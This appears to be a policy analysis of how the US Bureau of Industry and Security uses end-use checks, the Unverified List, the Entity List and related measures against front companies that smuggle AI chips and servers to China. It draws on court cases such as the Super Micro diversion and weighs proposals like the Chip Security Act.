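The policy applies to any foreign government, but it is less useful in transit hubs, where AI chips often change hands. BIS may fail to verify a buyer there because the buyer's office is empty or because BIS never sent anyone. Neither counts as obstruction by the host government, so neither starts the 60-day process.

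Hong Kong is the hardest case to classify. The EAR treat it as part of China, and the audit figures do not separate it from the mainland. BIS had an officer posted there in late 2024. Kelley Drye and Baker McKenzie describe the conditions for checks in China without mentioning Hong Kong, so it is unclear whether visiting a company there requires Beijing's approval.

If the authorities refuse to allow a check on a Hong Kong trading company, BIS can move the company to the Entity List without evidence about the company itself. If the check fails because the company has closed its office, BIS needs that evidence and has no deadline for escalating the case. A company that disappears can therefore face a lower risk of escalation than one that stays open under an uncooperative government.

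Elsewhere, BIS has completed checks. The 33 parties it cleared in August 2023 included one each in Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Türkiye and Indonesia, and two in Pakistan, according to the Federal Register. Where governments allow checks, the number of officers may limit BIS more than the host government does. Malaysia, for example, had no officer of its own in late 2024. A bill in Congress, H.R. 4505, would send export control officers to US diplomatic posts to conduct inspections and work with foreign governments, according to the advocacy group FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026). Sending more officers would do more for checks in the hubs than threatening governments that already allow them.

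### Whether the threat is still credible

A government will be deterred from delaying a check only if it believes that BIS will act. That was easy to believe in 2022. The bureau's *Export Enforcement* review counted 519 additions to the Entity List that year, the most ever. Only the nine Russian companies were added because of blocked checks, but BIS was plainly using the list. Axelrod later said that BIS's nominations had produced more than 900 additions over three years, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Era for Export Enforcement Likely to Endure, Official Says*.

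According to Miller & Chevalier's count, the additions had stopped by the first half of 2026. The Unverified List has apparently not changed since April 2025 either, so neither step of the policy has produced a visible result for well over a year.

The most likely reason is the trade truce between the United States and China. The additions stopped around November 2025, when BIS suspended its Affiliates Rule as part of that truce. The timing does not show whether the committee has stopped approving new names or BIS is holding back names that the committee has approved. The distinction matters little to a Chinese official deciding whether to schedule a visit, because in either case Washington may prefer to avoid a listing that would disturb the truce.

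The absence of additions could also be a sign of success, because if the threat of listing persuades China to allow the checks, BIS has nobody to list. Counting the requests to China that have gone unanswered for more than 60 days would test this. If there are none, the policy is working, and if there are dozens, BIS has stopped enforcing it. BIS should be able to produce this number, although its managers did not know about the 99 open verifications until auditors found them.

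The slowdown cannot be blamed on this policy alone, because most Entity List additions are unrelated to blocked checks. But the policy depends on the same committee and willingness to publish names as those other additions. Its effect also depends on what a company stands to lose. A Chinese manufacturer that can buy ordinary American parts without a license would be badly hurt by being added to the Entity List, so it has strong reason to press the ministry to allow a visit. A buyer that wants only advanced AI chips has much less reason to do so, because it already needs a license for them.

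A bill from Representative Ann Wagner (H.R. 8169, included in FDD Action's April 2026 alert) would require the committee to vote within 30 days on proposals to add, remove or change an entry. Officials would then presume denial for license applications involving companies added this way. The deadline would help with cases stuck in the committee, and could help a company that has passed its check and is waiting to come off the Entity List. It would not help if BIS never sends the committee a proposal.

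## How well the list works against short-lived trading companies

Listing a front company affects only the orders it places afterwards, so BIS has to publish the name while the company is still buying. In the smuggling cases that have reached US courts, the buying lasted between eight months and almost three years, which might have been long enough. But BIS must first choose one of the company's shipments for a check, the check must fail, and BIS must then decide to list the company. Most fronts will probably avoid being listed because one of these steps doesn't happen.

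### How long a front company keeps buying

Company registers would be the best evidence of how long trading companies last because they record when a firm opened and closed, but nobody appears to have published those dates for companies that buy chips for China. Criminal cases give a rougher idea.

ALX Solutions in El Monte, California, was one of the longest-running fronts. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025), prosecutors say its two founders set it up shortly after BIS began requiring licenses for the chips, and that it exported them from October 2022 to July 2025. People connected with Hao Global exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia processors over a shorter period, between October 2024 and May 2025, according to court documents described in the Justice Department's *US Authorities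 Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. A complaint the Justice Department (2025) filed in Texas against another alleged smuggler covers just over two years, up to December 2025.

These dates could understate or overstate how long fronts usually trade. They cover the period in which prosecutors say the crimes took place, which may have ended only because investigators stepped in. But a front that places two orders and closes leaves much less evidence and is less likely to end up in court, so the typical front may trade for a much shorter time than these did.

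Even with more time, BIS could not have put ALX on the Unverified List, because the list covers only foreign parties and ALX was an American company. Investigators found at least 20 shipments from ALX to shipping and freight companies, and BIS could have listed any of those companies that were foreign and failed a check. The four people in a Florida case, described in the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*, also all lived in the United States.

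### How long a listing takes

BIS does not publish how long it takes to add a company to the list after a suspicious shipment. The table adds up the time each step takes in a smooth case and in a slow one. Many of the figures are assumptions, as the last column shows.

| Step | Smooth case (months) | Slow case (months) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment to selection | 1 | 12 | Smooth: assumed. Slow: one specialist searched the past 12 months, another up to five years |
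| Selection to visit | 1 | 6 | Both assumed |
| Visit to final rating | 0.25 | 12 | Smooth: BIS's five-day deadline for specialists, plus an assumed two days for the supervisor. Slow: half of the 76 stalled checks in China and Hong Kong had been open for more than a year |
| Rating to nomination | 0.25 | 3 | Both assumed |
| Nomination to publication | 1 | 9 | Smooth: assumed. Slow: the longest gap between rounds of additions from March 2023 to April 2025 |
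| Total | 3.5 | 42 | |

If everything goes smoothly, BIS can list a company three and a half months after the shipment it checks. If BIS had checked Hao Global's first shipment and listed the foreign recipient that quickly, more than half of the alleged smuggling period would still have remained. In the slow case, a listing takes three and a half years, longer than any of these operations lasted.

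The smooth case understates the wait for publication. BIS adds companies in batches, and from March 2023 to April 2025 a nomination made on a random day would have waited three to four months for the next one. BIS has apparently published no batch since then, so a front company that opened in the summer of 2025 could have traded for more than a year without risk of being listed.

Servers move much faster than this. In the Super Micro case, $510 million worth allegedly went to China in about three weeks. BIS's internal watch list avoids the wait for publication, although auditors found long delays there too.

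### The odds of a check

The timetable applies only if BIS checks the company. Based on figures from the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, BIS selected about one in 10,300 exports to China and Hong Kong for verification in fiscal 2024. If each shipment has a chance *p* of being selected and a front company receives *n* shipments, the chance of at least one check is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table uses 20 shipments, the minimum that investigators found for ALX. The multipliers in the first column are assumptions about how much better BIS's targeting is than random selection.

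| Targeting compared with random selection | Chance per shipment | Chance of at least one check in 20 shipments |
|---|---|---|
| No better | 1 in 10,300 | 0.2% |
| 10 times better | 1 in 1,030 | 2% |
| 100 times better | 1 in 103 | 18% |
| 350 times better | 1 in 29 | 50% |

Specialists look for risky shipments, so the top row is too low for an obvious front. The right row is harder to identify. To do 100 times better than chance, BIS would have to spend all its checks on the riskiest 1 percent of exports, and every one of the front's shipments would have to be in that group. That seems a lot to expect of staff who search shipping records by hand. BIS also cannot easily test how well it chooses shipments to check. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General concluded that BIS has no real ability to measure how much its checks improve compliance.

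Even a failed check usually does not lead to a listing. In the Russia and Belarus audit, BIS listed parties after about one unverified check in 12. Assuming that BIS lists chip buyers at the same rate and that every check on a front ends unverified, a front with an 18 percent chance of being checked has a 1.5 percent chance of being listed. If BIS had also listed the 19 parties that specialists later said they should have nominated, the chance of a listing would be about 5 percent.

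The calculation treats each shipment as a separate draw, which is often wrong. A worried supplier or an informant can lead BIS straight to a company, making a check very likely. The table's figures are far too low for a front company that has been reported in this way.

Smugglers can also disguise their shipments. In the Hao Global case, they allegedly falsified paperwork to misclassify the goods and hide the recipients. A specialist filtering export records for AI processors would not find a shipment declared as something else.

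The figures also do not cover goods that reach China through another country. A server that goes from California to Taiwan and on to Thailand does not count as an export to China or Hong Kong, and BIS has not published comparable odds for that route. The number of shipments is also a poor guide to how many chips were shipped, since 20 shipments could contain 20 servers or 2,000.

Finally, a smuggler can divide the orders among several companies. Suppose four companies take five shipments each. If targeting is 100 times better than chance, the group still has an 18 percent chance of a check, but each company's chance is only about 5 percent. If BIS lists one of the four, the other three can keep buying.

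### A buyer that BIS did inspect

The largest chip smuggling case so far involves an intermediary that BIS visited. In the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that two Super Micro insiders and an outside broker used a Southeast Asian company, identified in the indictment as Company-1, as the false end user of servers meant for China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Many went from the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1, which allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

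The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The allegations against Liaw and Chang remain unproven, and Super Micro is not a defendant.

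People were suspicious of Company-1 long before the indictment. Most of the dates below come from Hawkins and Lindberg's account of the indictment in *US said to suspect Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April–June 2024 | Company-1 brings Super Micro nearly $100 million in revenue in one quarter |
| October 2024 | Super Micro audits Company-1 and temporarily pauses shipments |
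| April 2025 | Super Micro's compliance team pauses shipments again, then soon lifts the hold |
| Late April to mid-May 2025 | At least $510 million of servers allegedly go to China |
| August 2025 | Super Micro audits Company-1 again; several days later BIS requests a hold on all shipments to it |
| December 2025 | BIS carries out a post-shipment verification |
| March 2026 | Prosecutors unseal the indictment |

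The real servers had allegedly already gone to China before the August audit and the December inspection. Prosecutors say the defendants filled warehouse space with non-working replicas for the audit, and that Sun and another broker prepared some of the replicas again for the BIS officer. Sun also allegedly made false statements to the officer.

BIS has not said how it rated the check. It had asked for the hold about four months earlier, so the officer probably arrived with doubts. If the replicas did fool anyone, a stricter inspection that required staff to start the machines might have exposed them. The visit still helped prosecutors, because the alleged attempt to deceive the officer became part of the criminal case.

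BIS does not appear to have put Company-1 on the Unverified List. Neither the Justice Department's announcement nor Hawkins and Lindberg's account mentions a listing. People familiar with the case told Hawkins and Lindberg that Company-1 is OBON, a company in Bangkok. US authorities have not publicly accused OBON of wrongdoing, and the reporters could not reach it for comment. If Company-1 is OBON, BIS did not list it while the scheme was running. None of the additions to the list from March 2023 to April 2025 were in Thailand, and BIS has apparently made no changes since.

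### What a listing might have achieved

The best argument for the list is that BIS can list a buyer without proving diversion, which can take years. The inspector general's auditors found that BIS had closed only 7 of the 290 cases it opened on Russia and Belarus in the period they reviewed, and noted that a case generally takes four to five years. The Super Micro investigation moved faster, but seven months passed between BIS's request for a hold and the indictment. A listing could restrict a buyer during that time.

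In this case, a listing might have come early enough to matter. If BIS had visited Company-1 during the pause in October 2024, failed to verify it and published its name in early 2025, the listing would have come before the $510 million of servers, about a fifth of the total, that allegedly went to China that spring. A listing comes too late to affect the shipment that BIS checks, but it may come in time to affect the buyer's later orders, which may be much larger.

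Listing Company-1 would also have legally required Super Micro to get a signed Unverified List statement from it, because in 2024 and 2025 a Thai-owned buyer in Thailand could normally get advanced chips without a license. That requirement might not have stopped the company. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes allegations that false leases made Company-1 appear to have enough data center space for the servers, and people willing to forge a lease would presumably also sign a false statement.

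The public warning from a listing might have made more difference. Super Micro's compliance team twice stopped shipments to Company-1, and Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds removed. A government listing is harder to explain away than a colleague's suspicion. Other server makers, which may not have known about Super Micro's doubts, would also have seen the listing. BIS's request for a hold seems to have become public only with the indictment.

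However, a warning does little when the seller's own staff are part of the scheme. Prosecutors in Taiwan have charged nine people over AI server exports to China, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). If the charges are true, at least some of the accused already knew more about the buyers than they could have learned from the list.

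For the list to work, exporters also need to believe that BIS will notice if they ignore a listing. In 2020 the inspector general found that BIS was not regularly screening unlicensed exports for restricted parties. Sales to companies on the Unverified List often don't require a license, so an exporter who skipped the signed statement at that time had a fair chance of going undetected.

The list is better suited to a buyer that has vanished, such as the Hong Kong consignee with no premises there, which BIS never nominated. An officer can establish in an afternoon that nobody is at an address, but may never find out more. Company-1 was a harder target because it had warehouses to show. OBON falls in between. When a reporter visited, its listed phone number didn't work and building staff refused entry but confirmed that its employees worked there.

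Publishing an address can be more useful than publishing a company's name. A new front can choose any name, but someone still has to handle the servers and deliver them somewhere. The freight companies that received ALX's shipments may have had other customers, staff and a reputation to protect. If BIS tried and failed to verify one of them, listing that company could disrupt every front that used it. A smuggler would probably find it harder to replace a trusted forwarder than a company that exists only on paper.

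### How a front can get around a listing

A listing works only if the listed company's name appears in the sale. In the Hao Global case, some of the processors went to Hong Kong under paperwork that allegedly disguised the recipients, so the sale might not have been affected even if BIS had listed the right trading company there.

Listing one company also leaves the rest of its network in place. Prosecutors describe a "rotating cast" of brokers around Company-1, with customers in China waiting for the servers. Those brokers did not need to appear as the purchaser or the end user. If BIS had listed Company-1, they could have taken the same customers to another company, provided Super Micro would accept it.

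A supplier may know little about a server after the first delivery. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that builds servers with Nvidia processors, said in late November 2026 that a server found in Shanghai had originally gone to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). The first buyer may have sent it to China or sold it to someone else who did. If BIS listed the first buyer because it could not account for the machine, exporters would learn to be careful with that company but would learn nothing about any later owner.

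In some cases the list plays no part because the goods are never exported. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* concerns three people who allegedly tried to get millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company and send them to China through Thailand. Hawkins and Lindberg describe a scheme through Thailand from the same month as "thwarted". The supplier and investigators mattered more than the list here, because BIS does nearly all its checks after shipment and would normally have had nothing to verify.

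When BIS lists a front company, the owner can open another. Suppose a new company with an office and a bank account costs $100,000, which is probably too high. The people in the Hao Global case allegedly handled at least $160 million of processors in no more than eight months, or about $20 million a month. If we also assume they kept 5 percent of that as profit, they would have earned about $1 million a month, enough to pay for a new company in about three days.

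If a listed company's owners could not trade for a month while a bank reviewed their new company or a supplier checked its references, they would lose another $1 million, ten times the cost of setting up the new company. A listing therefore deters them more when suppliers are slow to trust new customers. The listing has little effect if a supplier will ship AI servers to a company that opened last week.

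Company-1 would have been much harder to replace. According to the indictment, it was at one point Super Micro's 11th most profitable customer, and a new company could not easily have placed orders of that size without attracting attention. Listing it could have seriously damaged the scheme. But a buyer that large can also afford warehouses and convincing paperwork, which make it more likely to pass a check. Small traders with empty offices are much more likely to fail one, so the fronts that BIS can most easily list are mostly those whose owners lose little by starting again under a new name.

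## Choosing between the Unverified List and other measures

BIS has several other ways to restrict a suspicious buyer, and it can use more than one at once. The choice depends mostly on what BIS knows about the buyer and whether another shipment is about to leave. The speeds in the table are partly estimates, because BIS does not publish how long most of these measures take.

| Measure | Evidence BIS needs | Speed | Whom it binds | How a front can outlast it |
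|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal watch list | An unverified check is enough | Days, if staff keep up | Nobody outside the government; it prompts closer screening of license applications | Buy where no license is needed, or apply under a new name |
| Pre-license check | None; BIS only needs an application to check | Probably weeks | The parties to that application, which officials can refuse | Rent convincing premises, or misdeclare the goods and never apply |
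| Letter to one exporter | An unacceptable risk of diversion to a restricted end use | At once | The exporter that receives it | Order from another supplier |
| Unverified List | A failed end-use check | Three or four months after a shipment, at best | Anyone selling the party items subject to the EAR | Open a new company |
| Entity List entry for a firm | Specific facts about the firm's conduct or the risk it poses, and a majority vote | Probably months | Anyone selling the firm the items in its entry | Open a new company with no ownership link on paper |
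| Entity List entry for an address | A verified link between the address and many risky companies, and a majority vote | Probably months | Anyone selling those items to a company that uses the address in the deal | Move |
| Temporary denial order | Good reason to expect a violation soon | Days | Anyone dealing with the named party in items subject to the EAR | Open a new company, or wait for the order to lapse |

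### Stopping the next shipment

If servers are already ready to ship, a public listing will come too late. The watch list is faster, but it works only if someone applies for a license and the reviewer sees the warning. GAO found that BIS does not give the other agencies that review applications ready access to all the relevant information, which is spread across several classified and unclassified systems. A Defense Department reviewer may therefore have to ask BIS what it knows about a buyer.

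The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also tell one exporter that a particular sale needs a license, even if the rules would otherwise allow it without one. Trade lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. BIS can send one when there is an unacceptable risk that the goods will go to an end use restricted by the Export Administration Regulations, such as making chemical weapons. It can also give the notice by phone if it confirms it in writing within two working days.

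A letter binds only the company that receives it. BIS's request in August 2025 that Super Micro hold its shipments to Company-1 had the same limit, because other server makers could have kept selling. This limit matters less for AI chips than for most goods. Very few companies design the chips and not many build the servers, so letters to perhaps a dozen firms could cut a buyer off from most of the new supply, although they would not reach every broker with servers in stock.

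Some members of Congress want more oversight of these letters. McCaul's *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement* (2026), an amendment the congressman offered in June, would require the usual interagency review for any license application that results from a letter. A bill with a similar name passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee that month, and Global Sanctions' *Licence Enhancement Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee* (2026) lists uncertainty about the letters among the reasons for the bill. The amendment covers only the applications, so BIS should still be able to send a letter the same day.

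A temporary denial order is the fastest measure that binds everyone. Under section 766.24 of the regulations, the assistant secretary for export enforcement can sign one without hearing from the company first, if the order is necessary to prevent an imminent violation. BIS has to know only that a violation is likely, not when it will happen. An order normally lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it.

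Denial orders can also cover people and companies that the Unverified List cannot. An order can name an American company, so BIS could have used one against ALX Solutions, the alleged front in California. BIS can also extend an order to people and firms connected to the target through ownership, a position of responsibility or business dealings, which could include a director who opens one company after another. BIS normally has to notify them and let them respond.

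An empty office is not enough to justify a denial order, because it doesn't show that anyone has broken the rules or is about to. BIS would need more evidence, such as a false end-user statement and another purchase order from the same buyer.

### Listing an address

Since June 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has been able to put an address on the Entity List without naming any company there. The restrictions then apply to any company that uses the address and is a party to the sale, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Additional Export Restrictions to Counter Russian Aggression*. BIS began with eight addresses in Hong Kong linked to shipments to Russia. According to Akin Gump, BIS said it had verified that each was associated with a significant number of risky companies. BIS added four more addresses that November in its *Additions and Revisions of Entities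 to the Entity List* (2024).

Listing an address is really aimed at the firms that rent addresses to shell companies. BIS had traditionally avoided naming these firms because they rarely appear in export paperwork. If an address is listed, the firm's other customers there may need licenses too, so the firm has a reason to vet new clients.

Export Compliance Daily's *Adding Only Addresses to Entity List Could Cause Screening Challenges, Industry Says* (2024) reports industry representatives' objection that entries with only an address would be hard to screen. The difficulty is real, because companies write the same Hong Kong address in many ways and an honest tenant can share it with dozens of front companies. Hillary Hess, who ran BIS's regulatory policy division, replied that the entries were meant to "get at the shell company problem", which had existed for all 36 years Hess had worked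 there.

An address entry can outlast the companies it covers. Several companies on the Unverified List have used the same room in Hong Kong's Lockhart Centre. If BIS had been able to list the room itself in 2016, when it listed the first of them, the restrictions would have covered the later ones from the day they moved in. A careful smuggler would have rented a different room, but the repeated use of this one suggests that some smugglers don't take that precaution.

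### The Affiliates Rule

The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would make it harder for a company on the Entity List to keep buying through a subsidiary. Without the rule, the restrictions cover a listed company and its branches in the same country, but not its legally separate subsidiaries. BIS has had to find and list each subsidiary, and the owner could respond by opening another.

Under the rule, Entity List restrictions automatically cover any foreign company that is at least 50 percent owned by listed parties. The Federal Register (2025) explains that BIS adds their stakes together and counts indirect ownership. If one listed company owns 30 percent of a distributor and another owns 25 percent, the rule covers the distributor. If a listed company owns half of a holding company that owns half of a trading firm, the rule covers the trading firm too, even though the listed company's effective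 share is only 25 percent.

The exporter must determine who owns its customer, and can be liable for a violation even if it didn't know it was committing one. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), a listed entity's stake in the customer is a red flag if it is a significant minority stake or if its size is unknown. If the size is unknown, the exporter must find out more, apply for a license or identify a license exception that fits.

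The rule is suspended. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce with China. The rule will take effect again then unless BIS acts again.

BIS estimated that the first year of the suspension would save exporters 245 license applications, less than 1 percent of those it handles in a year. Either the rule affects few sales, or BIS expected most exporters to drop affected customers rather than apply for a license.

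Even when it is in force, the rule does not cover the owners or affiliates of parties on the Unverified List. BIS reasoned that an affiliate may not meet the test for listing, which is that BIS tried and failed to check a party's transaction. This exclusion fits the list's purpose, but it lets the owner of a listed trading company keep buying through a sister company. BIS invited comments on whether to extend the rule to the Unverified List.

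Extending the ownership rule would not help much against fronts, because it covers only companies that a listed party owns. If the same person owns two trading companies and BIS lists one, the rule does not cover the other, since it is not a subsidiary of the listed company. For the rule to cover it, BIS would have to list the owner.

The rule also misses nominee owners, people who hold shares in their own names on behalf of someone else. Suppose a company on the Entity List pays a former employee to register a trading firm in Kuala Lumpur. An exporter that checks the company register will find the former employee listed as the sole owner, so the red flag for unknown ownership never comes up.

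Many fronts do not need a nominee, because a buyer in China can pay a broker for each shipment without owning any part of the broker's company. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) goes a little further in its November 2026 chip rule, where it expects data centers and chip exporters to look for direct or indirect control of their customers as well as ownership. But control through a private agreement is even harder to find than a hidden shareholding. An exporter is more likely to notice that a three-month-old company with one employee has ordered $20 million of servers.

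### Three buyers

If an officer finds an empty room at the address of a Hong Kong trading company, and nobody answers the phone, staff should add the company to the watch list the same day and ask its known suppliers about open orders. If there are any, BIS should consider sending those suppliers a letter. BIS should also nominate the company for the Unverified List without waiting for evidence of diversion, because that evidence may never emerge.

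By then the company may not matter much. The forwarder that collected the servers probably still exists, so BIS should check it next and list it if that check also fails. If several companies have disappeared from the same address, BIS has some evidence to support an address entry.

**A buyer that exists but cannot account for all the servers.** A company in Malaysia took delivery of 64 AI servers, but only 44 are in its data center and it has no records for the rest. The Unverified List is the best measure for this buyer because the company has premises and customers to lose, and it can get off the list by showing where the missing servers went.

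BIS could give the company two or three weeks to find the records before listing it. A longer wait would be risky if more servers are on order, so BIS should hold any pending license applications in the meantime. Forged records would be evidence for adding the company to the Entity List, and an order about to ship from a country where BIS cannot rely on licensing could justify a temporary denial order. If the company cannot find the records, putting it on the Unverified List is enough.

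**A buyer whose government refuses the visit.** A factory in Suzhou is willing to admit an officer, but China's Commerce Ministry has not approved the visit. Nothing suggests that the factory is about to break the rules, so a denial order would be wrong and BIS would struggle to justify a letter. BIS can follow its policy of two 60-day periods and meanwhile refuse to license advanced chips for the factory until an officer has visited.

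BIS should go to the End-User Review Committee immediately if it has separate evidence that the factory is diverting goods. The 60-day periods are for cases where the missing visit is the only problem.

### Proposals to tighten the list

One way to strengthen the Unverified List would be to require a license for advanced chips sold to any party on it. No bill or major study from 2025 or 2026 appears to propose this. The closest proposals are based on the chips' destination. For example, Mast's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would write into law a license requirement for chips going to countries of concern.

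The change would do little harm. Most chip sales to China, Malaysia and Singapore already need a license, and only about 80 of the listed parties are elsewhere. Few of those 80 are likely to want AI servers. The main objection is that a legitimate company could lose a sale because its government blocked a check, and license reviews are already getting slower. But BIS could still approve the application, and these are the buyers it should review before the chips ship. The benefit would also be small, since a front could still order through an unlisted company.

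Faster publication would probably help more, and BIS could do it without a new law by adding names every month instead of saving them up. Representative Ann Wagner's bill to set a 30-day deadline for committee votes covers only the Entity List, and nobody seems to have proposed an equivalent for the Unverified List. Publishing faster would cause more mistakes, like the apparent one with Plexus (Xiamen), but that is tolerable if BIS removes names as quickly as it adds them. A deadline would not solve the present problem, though, if BIS is holding back names to protect the trade truce.

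BIS could also put addresses and directors on the Unverified List. It would have to amend section 744.15 for an address alone to trigger the list's requirements. No one currently seems to be proposing to list directors. Listing them would make it harder for someone who personally runs several front companies to start again under a new name, but it would do little against an owner who hires nominees. Exporters would also get false matches because many people share the same name. Publishing each director's birth year and past companies would reduce false matches but leave directors with somewhat less privacy.

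### Checks before shipment and more officers

For new trading companies, the most useful check comes before the first delivery. No one seems to have proposed making such checks compulsory, but a June 2025 proposal from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, comes close. It suggested that BIS use its existing powers to require notification of controlled AI chip exports. If exporters gave notice before shipping, BIS could choose which new buyers to visit. CNAS also wanted chip companies to strengthen their own checks and demand the same of their distributors. It also proposed a whistleblower program, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025).

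Visiting new buyers would take up officers' time and delay honest startups. At the 2025 pace of about 135 checks per officer, visiting 1,000 a year would occupy seven or eight officers. The delay is easier to defend because a real data center takes months to build and fit out, and a few weeks' wait for an inspector should rarely hold up its opening.

BIS would have to define "new" carefully, because a smuggler can buy a company registered years ago. Whether the company has bought advanced chips before would be a better test than its founding date.

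Exempting small orders would save officers' time but invite smugglers to split their purchases. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* makes a similar point about a license exception in the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let firms in many countries each buy up to 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips a year, worth $42.5 million. Because anyone can set up a shell company online within days for as little as a few thousand dollars, the paper proposed a limit of 200 chips. To get 10,000 chips in a year, a smuggler would need six companies under the higher limit and 50 under the lower one. Even at $5,000 each, 50 companies would cost only $250,000, compared with about $250 million for the chips. The lower limit would help mainly because 50 companies are harder to run and easier to notice than six.

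More checks would require more people. BIS wants 65 enforcement officials abroad, and CNAS (2025) argued in September that the agency is "chronically understaffed" and mostly punishes violations after the fact. Senator Andy Kim also supports more funding for BIS (Office of Senator Cramer, *Cramer, Kim Introduce Legislation to Ensure American Export Security*).

Critics can answer that BIS has not used its existing staff well. According to GAO, it had no consistent way of choosing which checks to make, and about 9 percent of its funded positions were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024. That is a good reason to improve how BIS chooses checks, but not to delay hiring, because training an officer and arranging a post abroad take time.

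### Location checks on the chips

The Chip Security Act would check the chips instead of the buyer. It would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that can help reveal whether someone has diverted them. The bill dates from May 2025 and passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42 to 0, according to Legis1. Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the annual defense bill (Huizenga 2025, *Chip Security Act*).

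One such mechanism measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal. A computer at a known location sends a message, and the chip replies with a code that only that chip can produce. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the round trip from a computer in Kuala Lumpur takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most about 500 kilometers away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometers away, would need at least 25 milliseconds.

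A remote check that the chip itself must respond to could have exposed the non-working replicas in the Super Micro case, because a replica has no chip that can respond. It would also keep working after the first buyer sells the server. But a slow response could just mean a busy network, and a chip that is switched off or disconnected cannot respond. BIS would still have to send an officer to find out why.

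The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says chips already transmit data about their temperature and power use. It argues that companies cannot fairly oppose deployment and then complain that the technology is untested at scale.

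The supporters have the stronger argument on whether Nvidia can build such a system. It is less clear how well the system would withstand smugglers who control the machines and have millions of dollars at stake. A trial on a few thousand exported servers would help answer that question and need not delay the law.

The bill leaves the choice of mechanism to the Commerce Department, so it may also produce something much weaker than signal timing, such as periodic inspections or statements from the company. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a writer with no legal background, points out that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, or the company can move the evidence first. Statements are weaker still, because a front company can lie.

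The committee's March 2026 version gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, up from 180 days in the original. In July, negotiators planned to include the bill in the Senate's defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). The final text was still under negotiation in mid-November. If it becomes law in December 2026, exporters may not have to comply until the end of 2027.
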